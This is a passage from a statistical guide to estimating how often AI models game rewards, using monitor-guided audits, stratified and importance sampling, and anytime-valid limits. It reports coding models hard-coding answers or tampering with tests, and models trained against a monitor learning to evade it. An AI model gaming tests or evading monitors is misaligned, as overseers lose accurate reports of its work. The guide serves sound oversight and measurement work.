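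Li also warns that a computer has to search for the worst case, and that stopping the search too early makes the result look better than it is. In the machine example, stopping at one plausible point gives a reliability of 72.3% instead of 68.1%. In a gaming audit, the same mistake would make the upper limit too low.

Trying every division is practical only with a few strata, since 300 gamed outputs can be divided among ten strata of 400 items in about 6 × 10^16 ways. The statistics notes therefore also describe a faster method, which tests each stratum separately and combines the results with Ronald Fisher's formula. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, use this formula to audit statewide elections in Colorado, where some counties can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it and others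 can't. Their method considers every way to divide errors large enough to change the winner between the two groups of counties. Fisher's formula can give tighter limits than Wendell and Schmee's method when strata differ a lot, but here it gives 0.58%, a looser limit than adding the separate limits gives.

None of these valid limits is below 0.30%, but that comparison is a little unfair to stratification. A random audit of the invented pool finds no reward gaming only 61% of the time, and otherwise its limit is at least 0.47%. Averaged over all possible results, the limit is about 0.38% for the random audit and 0.39% for the stratified audit with Wendell and Schmee's method. An auditor who stratifies and uses their method therefore gets an estimate with about half the standard error of the random audit's, and an average limit that is almost as low.

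### Limits that are too low

Some methods give much lower limits by assuming the unflagged stratum is safer than the audit has shown. The usual margin of error formula, for example, takes the rate among unflagged outputs to be exactly zero if the audit finds no gamed outputs there. With seven gamed outputs found in the flagged stratum, it gives an upper limit of 0.07% for the pool. If the monitor had missed 1,000 gamed outputs instead of 100, the true rate would be 0.14%. All 835 unflagged audits would still be clean 43% of the time, and in those cases the formula would still give about 0.07%.

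Spertus and colleagues show that the standard t-test for stratified samples fails in the same way. In their example, 99% of the values in each of two strata lie just above a threshold and 1% are zero, so the true mean is exactly at the threshold. If 50 values are sampled from each stratum, the combined sample contains no zeros 37% of the time. The sampled values then have no variation, and the test wrongly indicates that the mean is above the threshold, although its error rate is supposed to be 5%.

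Jaworski and Zieliński (2019), in *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions*, consider a buyer who gets goods from two suppliers and wants to know the overall share of defects. They average over every way the defects could be divided between the suppliers, instead of taking the worst case. A one-sided version of their calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.21% for the gaming audit. But this treats all divisions as equally likely, and a monitor might miss much more gaming than the average division implies. If it had missed 2,000 gamed outputs, the true rate would be 0.24%, but the audit of unflagged outputs would still find no gaming 18% of the time, and the limit would then usually be below the true rate.

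### What trust in the monitor buys

An auditor who is willing to assume that the monitor catches most gaming can get a far lower limit. Suppose all 1,000 audits go to flagged outputs and 40 are hits. With 95% confidence, at most 5.2% of flagged outputs are gamed, or about 518 outputs, which is 0.052% of the pool. If the monitor catches at least 70% of all gaming, those outputs are at least 70% of the total, so the limit for the pool is

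0.052% / 0.7 = 0.074%

This is a quarter of the limit from a clean random audit. The table shows how the limit changes with the assumed sensitivity.

| Assumed minimum sensitivity | Upper limit on the gaming rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.058% |
| 70% | 0.074% |
| 50% | 0.10% |
| 20% | 0.26% |

Even a modest assumption therefore helps. The limit stays below 0.30% as long as the monitor catches at least about 17% of gaming.

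But the auditor can't tell from the flagged audits whether the assumption is true. If the monitor caught only 30% of gaming, the pool would contain about 1,330 gamed outputs, or 0.13%. The auditor would still find about 40 hits and report a limit of 0.074%.

Auditing unflagged outputs can test the assumption, but the budget in the invented example is far too small. After 835 clean audits, up to 3,545 unflagged outputs could still be gamed. Even if the auditor knew that exactly 400 flagged outputs were gamed, they could conclude only that the monitor catches at least 10% of gaming. Showing a sensitivity of at least 70% would take about 17,300 clean audits of unflagged outputs. Planted cases can support the assumption with less auditing, but only for gaming that resembles them.

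A monitor's sensitivity can also vary widely between settings. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, labelled for shortcuts such as hard-coding the expected answers or changing the tests. They also count shortcuts that failed to earn a reward, so their category is wider than reward gaming. The model could edit the test file in one setting and only read it in the other.

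One monitor they tested was Qwen3-8B itself, asked whether a submission took a shortcut. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 68% of shortcuts overall, but only 6% where the model could edit the tests. Suppose an auditor gets 40 hits in 1,000 flagged audits of an agent that can always edit its tests. Using the 68% figure, the limit would be 0.076%. Using the 6% figure, which fits this agent, it would be about 0.84%, 11 times as high.

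### Reporting the raw hit rate

Without the weights, seven hits in the 1,000 stratified audits would give an estimated rate of 0.7%, 14 times the true rate, because the sample overrepresents flagged outputs.

OpenAI audited an enriched sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. But the audit covered only the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, where flawed tests are more likely. At least 16.4% of all problems in the benchmark therefore have such tests. The true share could be much higher, but the audit provides no estimate for the other problems.

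Jiang and colleagues address the same issue in a human audit of their labels. A language-model judge, GPT-5.4, had sorted most of the attempts into categories such as test tampering, hard-coding and honest work. An annotator who could not see the judge's labels then checked 305 attempts from the test set, the part of the data kept for evaluating monitors. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every final decision. The researchers chose how many attempts to sample from each category in each setting, including 60 cases of test tampering and 25 honest but wrong solutions from the read-only setting.

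In 97.0% of cases, the annotator agreed with the final label on whether an attempt was a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues state that the audit's rates describe the strata, not the whole collection. The labels mark 54% of the audited sample as shortcuts, compared with 20% of the test set, so the sample's raw share of shortcuts would be a badly misleading estimate for the collection.

The strata also differ in how much each disagreement matters. The annotator disagreed with four of the 60 test-tampering labels. If that share held for all 2,478 shortcuts in the editable setting, about 165 labels would be wrong. The annotator also found two shortcuts, both borderline, among the 25 read-only solutions that the judge had called honest but wrong. That stratum is much larger, with about 13,400 read-only attempts in the test set that failed the visible tests and weren't labelled as shortcuts. If 8%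 of those were also shortcuts, about 1,070 shortcuts would be unlabelled. Two cases are too few to support that estimate, but they show why an auditor should put more checks into a large stratum that looks clean.

### Leaving a stratum out

The same project initially missed shortcuts because it left one stratum unsampled. At first, Jiang and colleagues sent the judge only attempts that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and whose solution was at least 20 characters long. They labelled the rest as free of shortcuts. Later they had the judge check a random 1,000 of the unjudged attempts from the editable setting, and 104 turned out to be shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution, so the length rule had excluded them.

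The team then judged all 4,292 attempts of that kind, along with every read-only attempt that had failed the visible tests. This added 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of those now in the collection. It left 36,661 attempts unjudged, and the random sample suggests that about 0.55% of these, or roughly 200, are shortcuts.

The human audit alone would not have settled this. It included 30 of the attempts that had been labeled clean without being judged, and it confirmed that all 30 were clean. But by the exact zero-failure bound, up to 9.5% of such attempts could still have been shortcuts.

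Logs of real coding agents have similar gaps. A monitor may skip outputs too long for it to read, or sessions that crashed before it ran. These belong in their own stratum. If they make up 2% of the pool and the auditor checks none of them, the upper limit on the pool's gaming rate can't be below 2%.

### Changing the strata after seeing the results

The auditor must fix the strata before the audit. Suppose the 165 flagged audits produce seven hits and the 835 unflagged audits produce one, which raises the estimate to 0.16%. The auditor sees that the unflagged hit scored just below the suspicion threshold and lowers the threshold to include it. The flagged stratum now contains 11,000 outputs, with eight hits in 166 audits, and the estimate drops to 0.053%.

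That figure happens to be close to the truth, but the method is biased. An auditor who does this whenever an unflagged hit turns up will never count gaming in the unflagged stratum at its proper weight. Over many audits, the average estimate would be about 0.041%, a fifth too low. The audited outputs in the new stratum also aren't a random sample of its 11,000 outputs, because the auditor checked the 1,000 newly included ones at the lower rate. A better threshold is useful for the next audit, but the current audit has to keep its original strata.

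### Gaming that evades the monitor

A model trained to avoid a monitor's flags may learn to game in ways the monitor misses. Jiang and colleagues warn of this for monitors that read only visible text. Suppose the model in the invented case still games 500 outputs after such training, but the monitor now flags only 50 of them instead of 400, while still flagging 10,000 outputs in total. An auditor who checks 1,000 flagged outputs would find about five gamed outputs instead of 40. The company could then report an eightfold improvement even though the gaming rate had not changed.

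The stratified estimate would still be right on average, because it includes unflagged outputs. But with the same 165 flagged and 835 unflagged audits, its standard error would rise from 0.038 to 0.073 points, slightly higher than that of a simple random sample. The auditor might also miss the change, since there is a 68% chance that all 835 unflagged audits would be clean.

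## Giving each output its own audit probability

Dividing outputs into two groups, flagged and unflagged, discards most of the monitor's information. An output that scores just below the threshold gets the same chance of an audit as one with nothing suspicious. The auditor can instead use the suspicion scores to set a separate *audit probability* for each output, the chance that the sampling plan selects it, and correct for the unequal probabilities afterwards. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The same correction works for outputs from a modified model, which a later section covers.

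### How the weights work

In the simplest version, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every output and selects the output if the number is below its audit probability. The probabilities add up to the budget, so the expected number of audits is 1,000. Each gamed output that the audits find then counts as one divided by its audit probability, so one that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 gamed outputs.

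Write π_i for the audit probability of output i. The estimated number of gamed outputs is

estimate = sum of 1/π_i over all hits

Horvitz and Thompson published this estimate in 1952. To see that it is unbiased, let y_i be 1 if output i is gamed and 0 if it is clean, let s_i be 1 if the auditor checks it and 0 otherwise, and let π_i be the probability that the auditor checks it. The estimate is the sum of s_i × y_i / π_i over the whole pool. Only s_i is random, and its average value is π_i, so each term averages π_i × y_i / π_i = y_i. The sum of the y_i is the true number of gamed outputs.

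The proof holds however good or bad the monitor is, as long as every gamed output has an audit probability above zero. An auditor who checks only the 1,000 most suspicious outputs gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that. In the invented case, if the auditor samples only flagged outputs, the estimate will average 400 whether the unflagged outputs include 100 gamed ones or 10,000.

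### The best audit probabilities

When the computer selects each output independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1/π_i − 1) over the gamed outputs. The auditor does not know which outputs those are, but may have a predicted chance of gaming, g_i, for each one. The expected variance is then

sum of g_i × (1/π_i − 1) over the whole pool

Moving a tiny amount of audit probability, d, from one output to another raises the first output's term by about d × g/π² and lowers the second's by the same expression with its own g and π. Under the best plan, no such move can reduce the total, so g_i/π_i² must be the same for every output. The best audit probabilities are therefore proportional to the square root of g_i.

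An output that is 100 times as likely to be gamed should therefore get 10 times the audit probability. With only two groups, the rule gives 167 flagged audits, almost the same as the 165 from Neyman allocation.

Making the probabilities proportional to g_i itself gives the same variance as ignoring the monitor. In the invented case, 800 audits would go to flagged outputs and 200 to unflagged ones. The flagged part of the estimate would be very precise, but each gamed output found among the unflagged ones would count as 4,950. The standard error would be 0.071 percentage points, the same as in a simple random audit.

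Individual probabilities help most when the scores help distinguish gamed outputs from the rest among those the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the 90,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs contain 90 of the 100 gamed outputs that the monitor missed, and the other 900,000 contain ten. The square-root rule assigns 255 audits to flagged outputs, 363 to this borderline group and 382 to the rest. The standard error falls from 0.038 to 0.025 points. A random audit would need about 8,100 outputs to match that. Finer scores among the flagged outputs would help much less. If 1,000 of the flagged outputs contained 300 of the 400 gamed ones, using those scores would reduce the standard error only to 0.036 points.

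### Right on average, usually too low

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. When 165 flagged and 835 unflagged outputs are audited, each gamed output found counts as about 61 if it was flagged and about 1,186 if it wasn't. The 92% of audits that find no unflagged gamed outputs give estimates that average 400, while finding just one raises the average to nearly 1,600. Over all possible audits, the estimate averages exactly 500, the true number, but about 72% of audits give an estimate below 500.

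If a company repeated this audit every month, most of its estimates would be around 400, but about one in 12 would be around 1,600 even though nothing had changed. Averaging all the months would be much more accurate than discarding the high estimates as outliers, which would bring the long-run average back down to 400.

Large weights also magnify labeling mistakes. If the expert wrongly labels one clean unflagged output as gamed, the estimate rises by 1,186. Rechecking a gamed label therefore matters most when the output was unflagged.

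### Which intervals hold

The usual margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately normal. Here the sum usually has about seven contributions, and a rare eighth could be far larger than the rest.

As in the stratified audit, the formula also leaves out error from unflagged outputs when the audit finds no gaming among them, even though they account for 83% of the true variance. Audits that underestimate the gaming rate therefore also tend to underestimate their own error. If there are no unflagged hits, a 95% interval based on seven flagged hits still includes the true value of 500, but with four or fewer the whole interval lies below it. Overall, these intervals contain the true value in about 81% of audits instead of 95%, and in even fewer if the monitor has missed more gaming.

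If the plan uses only a few different audit probabilities, the auditor can treat the groups as strata and use a method such as Wendell and Schmee's. For any other set of probabilities, a standard tool called the Chernoff bound gives a valid upper limit. Let M be the largest weight that any output in the pool could have, and let x be the estimate divided by M. The auditor finds the number m, larger than x, that solves

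m − x − x × ln(m/x) = 3.00

and the upper limit is m × M gamed outputs. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the gamed outputs have the largest weight and are therefore the easiest to miss. With seven flagged hits and no unflagged ones, x is 424/1,186 = 0.36 and m is 4.24, so the limit is about 5,000 outputs, or 0.50%. Wendell and Schmee's method gives 0.37% for the same result. When there are no hits, m is 3 and the limit is 3M. In a random audit of 1,000 outputs from a million, every weight is 1,000, so this is the rule of three again.

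Another approach uses *e-values*, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. An auditor can test each possible gaming rate this way and keep the ones that are not rejected, without relying on a normal distribution. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) shows that any procedure based on e-values has a version that also uses a model's predictions. The resulting interval can be valid but wide, because no valid 95% limit after a clean audit can be much below 3M without further assumptions.

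### Keeping the weights under control

The simplest safeguard is a minimum audit probability. An auditor can set one by spreading part of the budget evenly over the pool and allocating the rest by the preferred plan. Spreading half the budget evenly gives each output in the invented case at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of an audit, so no weight can exceed 2,000.

The table shows the drawback of this and what it protects against, using the three groups from the earlier example. In the column for wrong scores, the lowest-scoring 900,000 outputs contain 60 of the 100 missed cases instead of 10.

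| Plan for 1,000 audits | Largest weight | Standard error if the scores are right | Standard error if they are wrong | Upper limit if all audits are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.30% |
| 165 flagged, 835 unflagged | 1,186 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.35% |
| Square-root rule, three groups | 2,354 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.70% |
| The same, half mixed with uniform | 1,404 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.42% |

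Mixing raises the standard error by 0.003 points when the scores are right and lowers it by 0.005 when they are wrong. It also greatly lowers the upper limit after a clean audit. An auditor who has never tested the monitor's low scores should probably accept the possible increase in standard error.

*Trimming* the weights means capping them after the audit, and it introduces bias. Suppose the auditor makes the 165 flagged and 835 unflagged audits but counts each unflagged hit as 300 gamed outputs instead of 1,186. The average estimate falls from 500 to 425, and the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 377 outputs to 192 because the estimate no longer makes rare jumps to 1,600. But if the monitor had missed 1,000 gamed outputs instead of 100, the true number would be 1,400 and the trimmed estimate would average about 650. The bias is largest when the monitor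 is worst, which is the case the auditor most needs to detect. A trimmed estimate may be useful for tracking changes over time, but a claim about safety should rest on the untrimmed weights.

### Adding the monitor's predictions

The Horvitz-Thompson estimate uses the monitor only to choose which outputs to audit. Prediction-powered inference also uses the monitor's predictions in the estimate itself. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this with unequal audit probabilities. If f_i is the predicted chance that output i is gamed, the estimated gaming rate is the average over the whole pool of

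f_i + s_i × (y_i − f_i) / π_i

An unaudited output contributes its prediction, and an audited one contributes its prediction plus a weighted correction. Over the random choice of audits, each term averages f_i + (y_i − f_i) = y_i, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. With equal audit probabilities, the estimator becomes ordinary prediction-powered inference.

In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès found that their method could save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. The savings come partly from predictions that are close to the truth for most items. Predictions help much less when gaming is rare, because even a well-calibrated monitor gives a flagged output only a 4% chance of being gamed. If that output is gamed, the prediction is off by 96 percentage points. In the invented case, adding such predictions to 1,000 random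 audits makes the estimate about as precise as 1,030 random audits would. Splitting the 1,000 audits into 165 flagged and 835 unflagged outputs makes it about as precise as 3,500 random audits would, and adding the predictions to that plan hardly changes its standard error.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels an auditor needs. They reduce to the classical formulas when the predictions carry no information, and a monitor for rare gaming comes close to that case under random sampling.

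Badly scaled predictions can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the auditor uses the raw flag as the prediction, with 1 for every flagged output and 0 for the rest. Since 96% of flagged outputs are clean, most predictions of 1 are wrong. If the computer selects outputs independently, the standard error rises from 0.038 to 0.083 points, which is worse than random auditing without a monitor. Tuned prediction-powered inference avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a factor, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased. The best λ here is 0.04, which turns each flag into a calibrated 4% chance.

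Zrnic and Candès direct labels to items the model is unsure about. For a yes-or-no label with predicted probability p, they make the audit probability proportional to the uncertainty, measured as 2 × min(p, 1 − p). For outputs that are probably clean, the audit probability is therefore proportional to p, which is no better than random auditing in the invented case. Mixing this rule half and half with uniform sampling, as later papers do in their tests, gives a standard error of 0.042 points. The whole gain here comes from the mixing, because it moves the probabilities closer to the square-root rule.

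### Robust, fixed-size and optimised plans

Three recent papers improve on this way of choosing audits. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address the risk that a confident but wrong model will assign tiny audit probabilities to items with large errors. Their method estimates the variance of a range of plans between the active one and uniform sampling, then picks the plan with the lowest. It also allows for mistakes in the error estimates by moving the plan closer to uniform when those estimates are less reliable. They prove that with consistent error estimates and a large enough sample, the result is no less precise than with either the active plan or uniform sampling.

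They recommend audit probabilities proportional to π^(1−ρ), where π is the active plan's probability and ρ runs from 0 (the active plan) to 1 (uniform sampling). If the active plan's probabilities are proportional to g, then at ρ = 1/2 the audit probabilities are proportional to the square root of g, which is the best rule for rare gaming. In tests on presidential approval, census incomes, and labels for news and online text, the robust plan was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and sometimes clearly better than both.

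Li and colleagues did not test a rare event, where finding the right point on the path would be difficult. In their survey experiments, they estimated the model's errors from an initial batch of labelled items. If an auditor spent 200 of the 1,000 audits on a random batch from the invented pool, the batch would contain no gaming about 90% of the time, so the auditor would have to rely on confirmed cases from earlier audits instead.

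When each output is selected independently, a plan for 1,000 audits will often produce 970 or 1,030. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) avoids this with a design from survey research. The design adjusts the selection probabilities so that each output keeps its planned chance of being audited, then repeats the draw until the sample has exactly the intended size. Skalnes and Oberst prove that in large samples this never increases the variance of the estimate. It helps most when the predictions are biased in one direction, because each extra audit then pushes the estimate the same way.

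In one test, Skalnes and Oberst distorted a model's predictions of Joe Biden's approval rating to be 35% too high on average. Fixing the sample size reduced the typical error by 16%. With a worse distortion, which put Donald Trump's approval at 65% when it was 30%, the fixed-size design still beat independent selection, but its error was 86% larger than a simple random sample's. The bad predictions had also determined which people to sample.

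For rare gaming, the benefit of fixing the sample size is mostly practical. In the invented case, fixing the size of a Horvitz-Thompson sample would reduce the variance by less than 0.2%. With the raw flag as the prediction, it would lower the standard error from 0.083 to 0.078 points, but tuning the predictions would help far more. The efficient version of the method also needs a table with an entry for each combination of output and audit, here a billion entries, or about 8 gigabytes. Drawing fixed samples from a few strata is easier.

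*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns the relationship between uncertainty and audit probability instead of fixing it in advance. Its method, OPAL, fits a smooth curve that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. The smoothness prevents a few bad uncertainty scores from producing extreme probabilities, so it gives much of the protection that mixing with uniform sampling would. In a comparison of heart enlargement in younger and older patients, OPAL made each label as informative as nearly three would be without it. In a harder task on breast cancer subtypes, sampling in proportion to uncertainty gained almost nothing over random sampling, but OPAL still improved on it.

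None of these three papers shows that its method works at very low rates. The lowest average rate that Skalnes and Oberst report is 30%, and the rarest condition in Ma and Candès's medical tests affected about 14% of a patient group. The theory behind the fixed-size design assumes that the auditor checks a stable share of the pool as it grows and that every audit probability stays above a fixed minimum, so it gives little reason to trust the design with 1,000 audits in a pool of a million.

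### A test on rare fraud

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, did study a rare event. They tried to estimate the share of fraud among 142,404 card payments, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. That rate is about three times the gaming rate in the invented pool. Their smallest budget was 2.5% of the payments, or about 3,560 labels, and they repeated each method 1,000 times.

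Three methods used a model's predictions to choose which payments to check and updated the model during sampling. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. With uniform sampling, the intervals contained it 92% of the time, whether or not the estimate used the model's predictions.

The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the samples often missed these, which would have lowered both the estimate and its apparent error. All three methods spread half of their sampling probability evenly across all payments, so each payment had at least about a 1.25% chance of being checked. But if each of the 39 had only that minimum chance, a sample would still miss all of them about 61% of the time.

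The better result for uniform sampling depended on a budget large enough to find between five and six frauds on average. With 1,000 random audits in the invented pool, the usual 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 39% of the time, because they shrink to zero whenever the audit finds no gaming.

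## Choosing the next audit from earlier results, and when to stop

In an *adaptive audit*, the auditor uses early results to choose what to check next. For example, if the first few hits all involve edited test files, the auditor might check more edited test files. This can find more gaming and give more precise estimates, but carelessness in weighting the results or deciding when to stop can make the estimated gaming rate many times too high.

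### An adaptive audit step by step

1. Draw a small pilot sample, using the monitor's scores to set the audit probabilities.
2. Use the results to update the predicted chance of gaming for each kind of output.
3. Set new audit probabilities from those predictions before the next draw, and keep a minimum probability for every output.
4. Draw and audit the next batch, and record the probability each output had at that moment.
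5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

Suppose a draw picks output i from a pool of N with probability q_i. A hit contributes 1/(N × q_i), a clean output contributes zero, and the estimated gaming rate is the average contribution. Dividing by q_i cancels the probability of drawing output i, as it does in a fixed plan, so the next draw contributes the true rate on average whatever the earlier draws found. The auditor can therefore change the probabilities between draws without biasing the estimate, provided each probability is fixed before the draw it applies to.

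This is why the auditor has to record the selection probabilities when the outputs are selected. Suppose outputs with edited tests had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection in the pilot, and one of those selected is a hit. That hit counts as 1,000 gamed outputs in the pilot's estimate. If the auditor then raised the probability for such outputs to 1 in 100 and applied it to the old hit, the hit would count as only 100. Since hits are what lead the auditor to raise probabilities, this mistake would repeatedly make the estimate too low.

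*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a design of this kind. The method audits at random until it has at least 30 human labels, then makes each audit probability proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the label. For rare gaming, this is almost the same as the square-root rule. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

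A random pilot of this size would rarely find any gaming in the invented pool. If the auditor instead checks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs, about four of the flagged ones will contain gaming, but there is a 99% chance that none of the unflagged ones will. The pilot therefore reveals almost nothing about the gaming that the monitor missed, and this missed gaming causes most of the error.

### What adapting gains

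Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed an adaptive method for measuring the accuracy of classifiers when one class is very rare. They sort the items into 256 bins by classifier score and start with the classifier's own predictions. After each batch of labels, they update the predicted labels in every bin and recalculate the best sampling probabilities. A label in one bin also shifts the predictions in neighbouring bins. They recommend small batches because frequent updates tend to improve precision.

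As the number of labels grows, the estimate provably converges to the true value and its error becomes approximately normal. The proofs require that every item that could affect the result keeps some chance of selection and that the weights do not vary too much. The normal approximation also requires the variance of each new draw to stabilize.

They compared the method with others on seven pools of data, repeating each test 1,000 times. They mainly estimated the F1 score, and the main comparison came after 2,000 labels. The adaptive method was best or tied for best on six of the seven pools. One pool contained 53,753 pairs of database records, of which about 50 were true matches, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. On this pool, random and stratified sampling had squared errors at least ten times those of the methods that favoured informative items.

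The stratified method in this comparison sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, which helps little when the target is rare. Neyman allocation would have been a stronger baseline. Ordinary importance sampling, which never updates its probabilities, did about as well as the adaptive method when the classifier's initial scores were accurate. Adapting therefore helps most when the initial scores are poor and the labels can correct them. With 1,000 audits and almost no hits outside the flagged group, an auditor of rare gaming has little evidence for correcting the scores.

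Pro-Active Inference, the method that Wu and colleagues tested on card fraud, changes how the auditor picks the next output. The sequential method by Zrnic and Candès goes through the pool in a fixed order and decides whether to audit each output, without returning to those it skips. Pro-Active Inference chooses each time from all outputs not yet audited. After every audit it can update its predictions, f, and it makes a new estimate of the gaming rate:

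(gamed outputs already found + sum of f over the rest + (y − f)/q) / N

The last term corrects the predictions using the new audit. Here y is the audit's result (1 for gamed, 0 for clean) and q is the probability that this draw would pick the output. The final estimate is the average over all rounds, and Wu and colleagues prove that it is unbiased at any sample size.

Excluding the fraud data, where the intervals failed, Pro-Active Inference was more precise than the fixed-order method at every budget tested on five of seven datasets. It also beat uniform sampling on five of the seven, but lost to it at every budget on the other two, a survey about online scams and a set of chemical compounds screened against HIV. On those two and a set of malware samples, the first update tended to make the predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues stopped updating the predictions, Pro-Active Inference overtook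 random sampling with predictions on all three. An auditor with only a handful of hits should probably keep the monitor's predictions fixed too, since one unusual case could distort them.

### Stopping at a hit

Suppose an auditor checks random outputs until the first hit, then reports one divided by the number audited. At a true rate of 0.05%, this takes 2,000 audits on average, and 1/2,000 is exactly the true rate. But the average of the reported rates is

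−p × ln(p) / (1 − p) = 0.38%

or 7.6 times the true rate. Early hits cause this bias. A hit on the tenth audit gives an estimate of 10%, and no number of late hits near 0.01% can easily balance that. Limiting the audit to 1,000 outputs hardly helps. Even if the auditor reports a rate of zero whenever the budget runs out without a hit, the average is still 0.35%.

An auditor who wants an unbiased estimate can decide in advance to stop after k hits, with k at least 2. If the last of them comes on audit n, the estimate is

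(k − 1) / (n − 1)

The auditor stops at hit number k, so the final audit is always a hit. The formula (k − 1)/(n − 1) leaves that audit out of both counts, which removes the bias exactly. The probability that hit number k comes on audit n, multiplied by (k − 1)/(n − 1), equals p times the probability that hit number k − 1 comes on audit n − 1. Those last probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the average estimate is p.

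The formula does not work for k = 1. The only unbiased estimate is then 100% if the first audit is a hit and 0% otherwise, which is useless. Larger values of k require many audits in the whole pool, where even two hits take 4,000 on average, but among flagged outputs ten hits take only about 250. For those ten hits, 9/(n − 1) averages the true 4%, while the plain ratio 10/n would average 4.4%.

### Searching around a hit

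Gaming often clusters, so an auditor who finds one gamed output will usually check similar ones. Including the gamed outputs found this way when estimating the gaming rate causes another large bias.

Suppose the 500 gamed outputs come from 50 tasks, each with 100 rollouts of which ten are gamed. The auditor draws 500 outputs at random and, after any hit, checks the other 99 rollouts of the same task. A single hit in the random draw therefore leads to ten hits in 599 outputs checked, a rate of 1.7%. Across all such audits, including the 78% that find nothing, the reported rate averages 0.40%, eight times the true rate.

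The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate from the initial 500 audits alone. The auditor can also include the extra hits by weighting them. A random draw of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of catching at least one of this task's ten gamed rollouts, so each of the ten counts as about 200 gamed outputs, and together they count as about 2,000, the same as the single initial hit did alone. The 99 extra audits show how much gaming this task contains, which may help the developer fix it, but not how many other tasks have the same problem.

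### Limits that hold whenever the auditor stops

Ordinary confidence limits assume that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. Suppose the auditor starts with a plan that allows no failures and extends the audit after each failure, up to the plan that allows three. A model exactly at the threshold then passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who checks an ordinary test continuously, with no limit on the sample, is certain to get a false positive eventually.

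A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. It gives a new interval after every audit, and at 95% confidence there is at most a 5% chance that even one of these intervals misses the true rate, however many audits are run. The auditor can therefore look at every result and stop at any time.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds confidence sequences from imaginary bets. For each possible gaming rate p₀, the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on the next output at odds that would be fair if p₀ were the true rate. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have more than one unit on average. If the auditor's money reaches 20 units, they can reject p₀ at 95% confidence.

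To set an upper limit on gaming, the auditor bets that outputs are clean. If the auditor stakes a share s of the money, each audit multiplies it by

- 1 + s × p₀/(1 − p₀) if the output is clean
- 1 − s if it is gamed.

If the true rate is above p₀, these bets lose money on average, so reaching 20 is evidence against all those higher rates too.

If the auditor stakes everything, s is 1 and each clean audit multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p₀). The money reaches 20 after about 3/p₀ clean audits, which is the rule of three. The bet shows that the limit holds even if the auditor did not fix the sample size in advance. The auditor can report a limit of 3% after 100 clean audits and 0.30% after 1,000, and can stop at either point.

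A single hit then loses all the money, and the limit can never fall again, though the limit already reached still holds. If the first hit comes on audit 800, the 799 clean audits before it have established a limit of 0.37%. But if the company needs to show a rate below 0.1%, this auditor can no longer do so with the same sequence of bets.

Smaller stakes survive a hit but grow more slowly. The table shows how many audits it takes to establish a rate below 0.1%.

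| Share staked | Audits with no hits | Extra audits per hit | Result at a true rate of 0.01% | Result at a true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | cannot recover | passes 74% of the time | passes 22% of the time |
| 90% | about 3,330 | about 2,560 | passes after 4,470 audits on average | may never pass |
| 50% | about 5,990 | about 1,390 | passes after 6,950 audits on average | passes after 19,500 audits on average |

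The best share to stake is 1 − p/p₀, where p is the true rate, so the auditor has to guess p. A wrong guess wastes audits but doesn't invalidate the limit. The auditor can also split the money in advance. With half the money on full stakes and half on 50% stakes, an audit with no hits takes about 3,530 outputs, and a hit still leaves money to bet with.

### Bets with unequal audit probabilities

The same method works when the auditor samples suspicious outputs more heavily. Suppose a computer makes each of 1,000 draws from the flagged outputs with probability 16.5% and from the unflagged ones otherwise, so the weights are again 61 and 1,186. The auditor must be able to cover the worst loss, so the largest weight limits the stake. At the largest allowed stake, an unflagged hit loses all the money and a flagged hit loses 61/1,186 of it, or about 5%.

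With no hits, the limit is about 0.35%. With seven flagged hits and no unflagged ones, it is 0.40%. Wendell and Schmee's method gave 0.37% for the same hits, but only for a sample size chosen in advance. Being free to stop at any time therefore raises the limit by just 0.03 percentage points in this case.

### Election and financial audits

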